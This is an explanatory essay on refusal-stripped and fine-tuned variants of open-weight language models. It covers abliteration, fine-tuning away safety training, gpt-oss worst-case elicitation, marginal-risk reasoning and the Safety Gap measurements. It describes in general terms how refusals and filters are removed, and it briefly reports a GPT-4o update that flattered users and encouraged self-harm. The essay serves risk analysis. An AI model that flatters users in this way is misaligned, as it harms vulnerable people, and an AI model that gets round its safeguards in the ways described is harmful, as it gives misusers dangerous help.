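# When a fine-tuned or refusal-stripped AI model is more dangerous than the original

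## What is a modified variant of an AI model, and why would anyone make one?

A variant of an AI model is a copy in which someone has changed the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made several variants of gpt-oss, a language model that it was about to publish for anyone to download. The company wanted to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone tried to misuse it, which ordinary testing could not show. One test was a set of questions about creating a biological threat, which call for long written answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so its score did not reflect how much it knew. Human experts score about 20%, and a variant that OpenAI trained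 scored higher than that.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials on a machine. During training, an algorithm gives the network an example, checks the output and adjusts the weights so that the next output is a little better. After enough rounds, the network has learned patterns that no programmer wrote down. The finished model is a file of these numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy or alter it. The same numbers store both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain questions, and the file contains no separate set of rules that someone could delete.

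*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers train a model. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most computing. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting pretrained model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in how to handle users' requests.

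Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the developer rewards the good ones, as judged by human raters or, for mathematics and code, by an automatic check. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Workers show the model which requests to refuse, and the training rewards it for doing so.

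Training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but some still get through, and some innocent ones are refused. Users have also found many jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. WXXI News mentions requests written as poems, and Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Unlike a change to the weights, which lasts as long as that copy of the model does, a jailbreak leaves the weights as they were. The next user gets the same model with its refusals intact, and the developer can train against the jailbreak once it becomes known.

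### How people change a finished model

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can continue fine-tuning it after the developer has finished. Many people do this for ordinary purposes, such as making the model better at handling a minority language, drafting legal documents or taking medical notes. Fine-tuning can also undo safety training, by rewarding the model for complying where the developer rewarded it for refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning for benign purposes accidentally brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

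Someone can remove a model's ability to refuse by editing its weights directly, without extra training. Users of this procedure call it abliteration. According to WXXI News, one hosting site listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that they outnumber models on the site whose makers removed the safeguards by other means.

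Refusals are only one safeguard against harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers can add safeguards at the system level. A filter can block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, or a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. Staff can check who holds an account, watch for misuse and cut someone off. These safeguards depend on the developer running the system. Someone who holds the weights can easily switch off a filter that came with them, as Casper and colleagues note. This doesn't create a variant, since the weights stay the same, but it leaves the model's own refusals as the last safeguard. People make refusal-stripped variants to remove those refusals.

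A great deal therefore depends on who can get the weights. With a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-5, users send requests to the developer's service and get answers back. With an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1 or gpt-oss, anyone can download the weights and run them on a private machine, out of the developer's sight. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because developers who publish weights often keep the training data and code to themselves.)

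The developer of a closed model can also withdraw an update. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI did this in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, after outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Customers can still modify some closed models, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. This lets a customer train a variant without holding the weights, and researchers have brought out harmful behaviour that way too.

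### Two kinds of variant, and two meanings of "base model"

Wallace and colleagues distinguish two ways a hostile user might modify gpt-oss, and both apply to other models. The user might train away the refusals, producing a refusal-stripped variant that answers requests the original (the model it was made from) declines. OpenAI calls its own versions "helpful-only", while those in public circulation are usually labelled "uncensored". Or the user might train the model further in a single field, such as biology or hacking, producing a domain-trained variant. Domain training need not have a hostile purpose, but the skills are dual-use, so a model trained for general science or for defending networks may also become better at causing harm.

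A variant can have both extra training in a subject and its refusals removed. OpenAI made its biology variant by training a model on biology and, in the same run, training it to stop refusing. Someone who sees only the scores from before and after cannot tell how much of the rise came from better biology and how much from the model answering questions it used to refuse. A variant can also have only one of these changes. A hospital's note-taking model may have extra medical training and refuse as firmly as ever, while a refusal-stripped variant may have had no extra training in any subject.

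Researchers use the term "base model" in two senses. Bengio and colleagues introduce it as the product of pretraining, before anyone has taught the model to refuse, but also use it for whatever a developer releases. Wallace and colleagues use "base gpt-oss" for a model that already had its safety training and had learned to use a web browser. The choice of baseline matters a good deal on the biological-threat questions. Almost any variant that gives sensible answers will show a large gain over the gpt-oss that OpenAI released, because that model scores zero. The gain over a pretrained model, which nobody has trained to refuse, could be much smaller (though pretrained models also follow instructions poorly, which causes other problems with their scores). It is safer to call the product of pretraining the "pretrained model" and the released model the "original". An original can itself be a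 variant of an older model, because people often modify and republish open-weight models that others have already modified.

### Who makes variants

Developers make modified variants to find out how much harm a model could do in an attacker's hands. Releases of open-weight models have usually come with figures on how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that these figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. They considered an attacker with technical skill, access to specialist data and a large computing budget, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's most effective internal methods, and did not release the resulting weights. Such work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do,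 whether by prompting, tools or further training. Developers have to do this before releasing an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Helpful-only versions are useful for closed models too. OpenAI treated the scores of a helpful-only version of o3, one of its closed models, as a rough upper bound on what an outsider could get from the ordinary o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

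Outside evaluators have a similar motive. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, worked with OpenAI to test gpt-oss on four more sets of biology questions before and after OpenAI's biology training. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators of open-weight models need tests like these, in which they tamper with the model before measuring it, because real misuse may well begin with tampering.

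Security teams want models that can imitate an attacker, because a model that refuses to write an attack is little help in checking whether a defence would stop it. SC Media reports that a co-founder of a commercial service for uncensored models wants defenders to be able to move fast by modelling bad actors. He has a commercial interest in this argument, and the service had not yet put robust identity checks in place, so it had little means of knowing which customers were defenders. Some security firms find stripped models valuable for staging attacks on their own systems, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. In the WXXI News article, Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, suggests that law enforcement could also use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

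Private users have various motives. Several users of the social network X said they used stripped models to generate pornography. Others object on principle to the companies' role. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for stripping refusals, regards an AI model as a tool much like a search engine, and complains that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His argument is strongest for sex, politics and satire, where people disagree about what a model should refuse, and much weaker for the questions on which gpt-oss scored zero.

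Some people want modified models to help them commit crimes. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls. Neither anecdote shows that a model gave useful answers, and the first rests on the person's own word. Better evidence is hard to get because stripped models run on their users' own computers, where developers can't see the questions. Hunter worries less about the information these models give than about their encouragement. He has watched them respond to a plan for a bomb with bubbly approval, and thinks this could push an isolated person further toward violence. The evidence is stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making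 synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Nearly all of these people start with a model that someone else has already trained at great expense. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, before developers train them to refuse. If so, most of the information about biological threats that a refusal-stripped gpt-oss can give a user was already in the weights when the released model scored zero.

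## How can a variant be more dangerous if the capability was already in the weights?

If gpt-oss already held most of what a refusal-stripped copy can tell a user, it is tempting to conclude that the copy makes no difference. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everything the variant can do was latent in the original. (A latent capability is one that the weights support but that the model does not show in ordinary use.)
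2. The danger of a weight file is whatever someone can get out of it.
3. Whoever could misuse the variant could have made it from the original.
4. So the variant adds no hazard.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that everyone who could misuse the variant could also have made it. If this is true, publishing the variant gives nobody a new ability, whether the modification uncovered an old skill or taught a new one. If it is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the other two premises are true. The original and the variant might store exactly the same knowledge, but many people might be able to get at it only in the variant.

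### What the premises assume

Researchers can test whether all of a variant's capability was already in the original's weights by checking whether removing refusals makes a model more able or only more willing, and whether extra training revealed a skill or taught it. This claim is more plausible for a variant that has only lost its refusals than for one that someone has trained further in biology. It also depends on what the original learned. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which developers filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and the resulting models knew much less about it, although the filtering that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. If someone later trained a filtered model on the missing material, the variant would have knowledge that the original lacked.

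Premise 2 is a decision about how to use the word "danger", so no experiment could refute it. It suits a developer about to publish weights, who has to plan for the most capable attacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is much less useful for judging what a variant adds, because it ignores who gets the dangerous material and how much money and effort they need. Under premise 2, an original that only a specialist team could convert would count as just as dangerous as a variant that anyone can run on a laptop.

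Premise 3 is also a factual claim, this time about people. It assumes that each would-be misuser can obtain the original weights, which is false for most people when the model is closed. It also assumes that they have the skill, data and money for the conversion. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work onerous. This establishes that somebody can do the conversion, but not that everyone who would misuse the result can do it or would take the trouble, since a person who could learn how in a month may well give up after an evening.

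People do share variants meant for harm. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Download counts would not settle whether premise 3 is true, though, because some people who download such a variant could have made it themselves in an afternoon, while others had no other way to get it.

### Three meanings of "capable"

The argument seems stronger than it is partly because "capable" can mean three things.

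Capability can mean what a model does when asked. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it roughly this way, as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which makes it observable and measurable. If the protocol is to ask a question and grade the answer, then the released gpt-oss, which scored zero on the biological-threat questions, was incapable of answering them.

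"Capability" can also mean what a model could do after some modification. By this standard, gpt-oss was capable all along, provided that the allowed modifications include everything OpenAI did to it.

Capability can also mean what a particular person can get from the model with their own skill, money and equipment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames tests of dangerous capabilities around what a model can enable a particular actor to do. For someone who cannot retrain a model and knows no working jailbreak, the released gpt-oss may offer very little help with a biological weapon, whatever its weights contain.

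Premise 1 is about what the original model could do after modification, but the conclusion is about what particular people can get. Anyone who infers the conclusion from the premise is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that everyone can make the modification.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid crediting models with intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for it is that the model was aiming at that task. One way to check is to change the input and see how the output changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. A model told to always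 output 57 would fail the first check, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

The evaluator then discards every output that was not an attempt and measures how often the rest succeed. For gpt-oss, this would remove the refusals, so the score of zero would no longer count as evidence of inability. If every output were a refusal, there would be nothing left to judge, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any task that a model rarely attempts. They also argue that, for most capabilities, safety training makes the model try much less often but doesn't change whether it would succeed if it tried. As evidence, they cite that safety training is easy to undo and changes the weights very little compared with earlier training.

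That supports premise 1 for refusal-stripped variants, with two reservations. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights. An evaluator can change the prompt, or how the software picks each word from the model's output, and still be testing the same model. Changing the weights creates a second model, and an ability that only the second model has does not strictly belong to the first. But they allow that if very little fine-tuning produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original already had it.

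The other reservation concerns a hypothetical model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get it to attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that most people would say it had lost the ability, and that this is a problem for their definition. They consider repairing the definition by counting only actions that are practically available to the model, meaning those it has some real probability of producing. Under the repaired definition, a variant of this model would be able to do something the original could not, even if every fact it used had been in the original's weights. No existing model refuses so reliably, so the case has limited practical importance, but it does show that having the knowledge for a task is different from having the ability to do it.

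They treat safeguards outside the weights differently. If a filter catches every harmful answer before the user sees it, the model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it. They compare this to a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap. A person who knows how to break vases cannot break this one until someone unwraps it.

Harding and Sharadin leave the abilities of users to another paper, but they give one example: inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware itself. Conversely, a model may be able to write malware while a beginner who gets only refusals from it can't make any. Their method for testing deployed models can be extended to such cases. For a closed model on a website, they vary only the prompt, because that is all the user controls. Someone with a downloaded model can in principle change everything, including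 the weights. In practice, that person can change only what their skill and hardware allow, and what they can get from the model is the best result within those limits.

### How much modification before "latent" covers everything?

Premise 1 needs a limit on how much modification is allowed. Harding and Sharadin note that fine-tuning a model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. Without a limit, someone could take a network of random numbers, put it through a developer's full training, and claim that the finished model's abilities had been latent in the random numbers. The premise would then be trivially true of every variant.

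One way to set a limit is to ask whether training elicited an ability or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that scores alone often can't settle this, because a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can both start at zero and improve with training. Their proposed measure compares the model's error on each training example, when it first sees that example, with the finished model's error on new examples of the same kind, and adds up the differences. The total estimates how much reusable information the training wrote into the weights. They think the distinction matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing, whereas a new ability requires more information from outside. If they are right, premise 1 gives some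 support to premise 3, since latent abilities will tend to need less data and computing to reach, though an amount that is small for a laboratory may still be too much for a lone amateur.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the size of the modification itself. Its measure is the length, in bits, of the shortest program someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score on a task. The program includes any training examples, altered weights or prompts it needs. If b bits are enough to reach a score of δ, the model is called (b, δ)-adaptable to that task. A shorter program means that more of the necessary information was already in the model.

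Some of these programs were very short. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached strong performance on some tasks by adding as little as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph. A pretrained model could also perform strongly, but getting its best performance typically took megabytes or gigabytes of additions, while a model that had been through post-training needed far less. A skill can therefore be much easier to bring out in a released original than in the pretrained model it came from. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the figures don't directly measure what weapons or hacking skills would require.

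They looked for a principled point at which a change stops being superficial and did not find one, so they report the whole trade-off between the size of the change and the score. Anyone who calls a skill latent should also say how large a change they are allowing and how good the result has to be. A model might need a change of only a few kilobytes to give passable answers on a subject, but many megabytes to give expert ones. If the limit were a few kilobytes, the ability to give passable answers would count as latent, but the ability to give expert ones would not.

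The measure covers only the finished program, not the work of finding it, which counts against the argument that variants add nothing. A skilled team could in principle need months to discover a 151-kilobyte change that a stranger could then download in a second. So even a modification that is tiny by this measure can make an ability available to people who would never have found it themselves.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws the line by probability instead. It separates tasks on which a model has practically no chance of success from tasks that it solves reliably, with a band of uncertain ones in between. In that middle band, a model's usefulness depends heavily on the user. Suppose the original model answers a technical question correctly once in every 100 attempts. An expert who can recognise a correct answer has a 95% chance of seeing one within 300 attempts. A beginner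 who can't recognise it ends up with 300 answers, about three of them right, and no way to tell which. A variant that is right nine times out of ten saves the expert some time, but it gives the beginner a usually correct answer, which they couldn't have picked out from the original's output even though the skill was already latent in that model.

### Measuring hazard against what a person already had

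A variant's added hazard is therefore best defined separately for each person who might misuse it, as the most harm that person could do with the variant minus the most they could have done with what they already had. The total added hazard is the sum of these differences over all those people.

"What they already had" includes search engines, textbooks, friends with useful skills and every other model they can use. If the original's weights are public, it also includes whatever the person could make from them. The difference is zero for someone who couldn't run the variant even with instructions, and for someone who already gets equally good help from another model. It is also zero, apart from the time and money saved, for an expert who could have made the same variant. The variant therefore adds something only for people who can use it, couldn't have made it, and have nothing as good.

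The idea behind this subtraction is older than the debate about variants. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on open AI, traces it to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, who urged people to think about open models in terms of marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models or older technologies already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make things worse, assesses how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions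 and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. For example, one study had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. They also cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to such information compared with the internet alone. The models in those two studies are now several generations old.

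Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in detail and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and no malicious user was known to have succeeded at it with an open model. That judgement was reasonable in February 2024, but it depended on how weak the models were, and the researchers expected such risks to change as models improved.

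The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent, where Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open image model can be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, non-experts can use it much more easily than Photoshop. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of the general image models, many of which run on a phone, but that a crackdown on the models tailored for this purpose was feasible and warranted. Restricting those variants when the originals are already widely available makes sense only if the variants add risk.

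A marginal-risk analysis depends heavily on its baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only through a closed service. They warn against assuming that the closed service would be safe, since users get around its safeguards too. The natural baseline for a variant is a world that has the original but not the variant. Using a world with no AI models would overstate the variant's marginal risk by including all the harm that the original already made possible, while assuming that every possible variant already exists would reduce that risk to zero.

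Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot by itself determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, and that it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. A further objection is that the baseline of "what people already have" rises with every release. Ten releases in a row might each add a little risk and pass as harmless, although together they add a great deal. Comparing each release with the current baseline is still valid, but measuring the total change also requires comparing the latest release with what people had at a fixed date in the past.

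### An invented example with 1,000 people

To illustrate the definition with made-up numbers, suppose that 1,000 people would misuse an open-weight model if they could get it to cooperate. Of these, 50 can modify the original to cooperate themselves, and 600, including those 50, can run a ready-made variant. If somebody publishes a variant, the number of people with a cooperative model rises from 50 to 600, an increase of 550.

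But somebody else might have published an equivalent variant anyway. If the probability of that is 0.9, the expected addition from this publication is only 0.1 × 550, or 55 people. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Expected number of people added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × (600 − 50) | 55 |
| 25 people can convert the original | 0.1 × (600 − 25) | 57.5 |
| 100 people can convert the original | 0.1 × (600 − 100) | 50 |
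| 300 people can run the variant | 0.1 × (300 − 50) | 25 |
| 900 people can run the variant | 0.1 × (900 − 50) | 85 |
| The chance of an equivalent variant is 0.5 | 0.5 × (600 − 50) | 275 |
| The chance of an equivalent variant is 0.8 | 0.2 × (600 − 50) | 110 |
| The chance of an equivalent variant is 0.99 | 0.01 × (600 − 50) | 5.5 |

The total of 1,000 affects the result only through the other figures. If the total doubled and the proportions stayed the same, the result would double to 110.

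The result depends most on the chance that someone else would publish. Raising that chance by one percentage point, from 0.90 to 0.91, lowers the result by 5.5 people. The number of people who can convert the original would have to more than double, from 50 to 105, to lower it by the same amount. This makes a precise answer hard to get, because researchers can measure how hard a conversion is, but the chance that someone else would have published is largely guesswork.

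The number of people who can convert the original matters more than it appears to in the table, because those people could also publish a variant. Suppose the only others who might publish one are the 50 converters, each with an independent 4.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 0.9, as before. If conversion were easier and there were 100 converters, that chance would rise to 0.99 and the expected addition would fall to 5 people. If it were harder and there were only 25, the chance would fall to 0.68 and the expected addition would rise to about 182. An original that is hard to convert is safer as long as nobody publishes a variant, but that difficulty also means the first published variant adds more people.

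The example also assumes that the 550 people who gain a cooperative model had nothing comparable before. If 400 of them could already get the same help by jailbreaking another model, only 150 would gain anything, and the expected addition would fall from 55 people to 15. The 50 people who can convert a model are also probably more skilled than the rest, and so more dangerous. If each of them could do 20 times as much harm as one of the others, a variant that multiplied the number of equipped people by 12 would increase the potential harm by only 55%.

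Timing complicates the 0.9. Even if a rival variant is certain to appear in six months, publishing now gives 550 people half a year's access that they would not otherwise have had. The discount can also mislead when several people apply it at once. If two people each publish a variant on the same day, each can truthfully say that the other's would have been available anyway and that their own added nobody, even though together they have equipped 550 people.

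## Does removing refusals make a model more able or only more willing?

A refusal-stripped variant might answer harmful requests because it knows more than the original, or because it knows the same things and refuses less often. If the original scores zero, as the released gpt-oss did, comparing the two scores doesn't show which explanation is right. If stripping changes only a model's willingness, then the original already had every ability the stripped model has, and premise 1 of the argument that variants add no hazard is true for refusal-stripped variants.

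In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured knowledge and willingness separately. They tested two families of open-weight models before and after removing the refusals: Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

### How the Safety Gap study worked

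An ideal test would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and check its answers against experts' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they used two substitutes.

To test knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless (one is about why a Windows account might store a password in one format and not another), but they cover subjects a weapon-maker or hacker would need to know. The researchers measured how likely a model was to start its response with A, B, C or D, and took the most likely letter as its answer without waiting for it to write one out. This gave them an answer even from a model that would most likely have refused.

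To measure willingness, they had another language model generate 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An automatic grader then classified each response as compliance or refusal. A model's compliance rate is the share of questions it answered.

They multiplied the two measurements together:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

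The safety gap is this figure for the stripped model minus the figure for the original. Dombrowski and colleagues stripped the models in two ways, by fine-tuning them to comply and by editing the weights directly.

Neither method changed the models' knowledge much. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, but stripping a Llama model never changed it by more than one percentage point. Compliance rose sharply. Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful biology questions. Dombrowski and colleagues report rates of up to 95% for stripped models, though some of the directly edited models in their tables reached 98% or more.

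As an illustration, suppose a model gets 85% of the knowledge questions right and stripping raises its compliance from 5% to 95%. Its effective dangerous capability, the product of the two, rises from 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04 to 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, a 19-fold increase, although the model has learned nothing. The real 405-billion-parameter model went from 3% to 80% compliance on biology when the researchers fine-tuned it. They did not manage to make a good directly edited version.

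### Why the gap widens with size

The table shows the biology results for the Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned to comply. The last three columns are products and differences of the others.

| Parameters | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, stripped | Compliance, original | Compliance, stripped | Capability, original | Capability, stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
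| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

When stripping doesn't change accuracy, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. A larger model is more accurate, so the same rise in compliance produces a larger gap. If stripping raised every model's compliance from 5% to 95%, the gap would be 0.50 for a model with 55% accuracy and 0.77 for one with 85%.

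Fine-tuning raised compliance more in some models than in others. The stripped version of the largest Llama was about twice as capable as that of the smallest (0.68 versus 0.33). Its accuracy was about 50% higher, which accounts for a little more than half of the difference. The rest came from higher compliance, since after fine-tuning the largest model complied with 80% of requests and the smallest with only 58%.

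The gap also fell between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, even though the stripped 70-billion model was more capable than the stripped 8-billion one. The original 70-billion model already answered 18% of the harmful questions, so stripping had less to add. The safety gap therefore measures how much the refusals were holding back, and a developer could shrink it by making the original refuse less, without making anyone safer. The capability column is a better guide to how dangerous a stripped model is.

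An evaluator who tested only the original models would not have seen this growth. They would have scored the smallest Llama at 0.01 and the largest at 0.03, and might have concluded that the two were about equally safe to publish.

Multiple-choice scores also understate the difference in knowledge between small and large models, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If each model guessed at random only on questions it couldn't otherwise answer, the smallest Llama would have been able to answer about 43% of the biology questions without guessing, and the largest about 80%. That would be nearly twice as many, though the largest model's raw score was only about 50% higher.

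### What the formula leaves out

Dombrowski and colleagues describe their formula as only a proxy. It combines a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions with its accuracy on harmless ones, and a model that does well on textbook biology may do much worse at the practical problems of making a weapon. Suppose a stripped model complies with 95% of dangerous requests and gets 85% of the harmless questions right, but could correctly answer only 40% of the dangerous ones. Its score would be 0.81, but the true figure would be 0.38. Comparisons between models would also be off if the gap between large and small models were different on practical problems than on textbook questions.

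Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model's accuracy doesn't depend on which questions it agrees to answer. That assumption could matter for an original model that answers only one question in 20, if those few are the vaguest or least dangerous, but it hardly matters for a stripped model that answers nearly everything.

A model can also comply with a request without giving useful help. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example from a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters. The prompt asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, and the model replied with a gloomy remark about the economy. The automatic grader counted this as fulfilling the request, but a second program that rates how offensive a text is gave it 0.04 out of 1.

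More recent tests also suggest that removing refusals makes a model much more willing to do harmful work but hardly any better at it. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) put 972 harmful prompts to directly edited versions of current and older open-weight models. In the main part of the study, a second automatic grader judged only 75% of the non-refusals to be harmful. Young also cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study Young cites, stripped programming models agreed to insert security flaws into code, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

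The Safety Gap results also come from only two families of models, whose safety training was fairly simple. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models designed to keep their safeguards after tampering, although they note that later work found such safeguards brittle. If a developer had kept the dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, a stripped version would comply with dangerous requests but could give little help.

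Young's results also show that models can be stripped to different degrees. He edited ten models in several ways, giving each attempt the same limited search for a good edit, and produced 42 variants. These refused between 0.6% and 90% of the harmful prompts. The variant that refused 90% refused slightly more often than its original, so the edit had failed, and a "stripped" label is therefore weak evidence that a model's refusals were removed. A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a model resists stripping, because some variants that other people had already published refused much less often than Young's best version of the same model.

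### What stripping costs in quality

A stripped model could be more willing but less able if removing the refusals damaged something else. Dombrowski and colleagues checked for this with 100 harmless trivia questions, graded by another AI model. They report that fine-tuning typically lowered scores by 10 to 30 percentage points. In their table, the Llama models they trained to comply lost somewhat less, from 23 points at 8 billion parameters to 5 points at 405 billion. Direct editing lowered the Llama models' scores by at most 2 points, and two of them scored a point higher than before. With only 100 questions, differences of one or two points mean very little.

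The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model shows why one test isn't enough. It lost 23 points on trivia, where it had to write an answer, but nothing on the biology questions, where the researchers read off its choice of letter. It had kept its knowledge but become worse at giving useful answers. The safety-gap formula does not include this loss. A rough correction would reduce the model's capability score of 0.53 in proportion to its lost trivia score, which gives 0.40. The directly edited version of the same model, which complied with 98% of the biology requests and lost one point on trivia, would score 0.72.

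Other researchers have since measured the damage from direct editing on newer models, with mostly similar results. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports general-knowledge scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, before and after an edit that removed refusals. As a control, it also tests an equivalent edit in a random direction, to show how much any edit of that kind disturbs a model. Removing refusals raised the score slightly in four models and lowered it in two. The biggest change was a drop from 74.7% to 72.6% in the largest Qwen model, where the random edit had almost no effect. Each score came from 1,000 questions, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

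Young's study covers models from 2026. He gave his 42 variants five tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction-following. Their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Four variants published by other people all refused less often than Young's best version of the same model, and their average scores stayed within one point of the originals'.

An extra version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was an exception. Young made it as a control for a technical problem with one kind of edit, and it lost 21.4 points on average and 53 points on one programming test. This version still refused about 20% of the harmful prompts, while another edit of the same original refused 0.6% and stayed within the usual range of loss, so removing refusals more thoroughly doesn't explain the damage. The damaged version had also passed the quick check that editing software uses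 to limit side effects. Young concludes that his results qualify the Safety Gap finding that direct editing preserves quality. It usually does, but someone who downloads a stripped model can't assume so without testing it.

Stripping could make a model more able if safety training had interfered with some other skill, but the measured gains are too small to support this as a general effect. They are less than a point on the general-knowledge tests and at most 0.9 points in Young's average. Stripped models answer more of the harmless questions that their originals wrongly refused, and Young found that such refusals fell significantly in 41 of his 42 variants. A biology student might therefore find the stripped model more capable, although stripping has not added to its knowledge of biology.

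### When the original hardly refuses

Stripping can't raise compliance above 100%, so it adds little when the original already answers most harmful requests, as the smaller Qwen models in the Safety Gap study did. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 75% of the biology requests. Direct editing raised this to 92% and lowered the model's accuracy by 2 points. The resulting safety gap was about 0.10, compared with 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after the same kind of edit.

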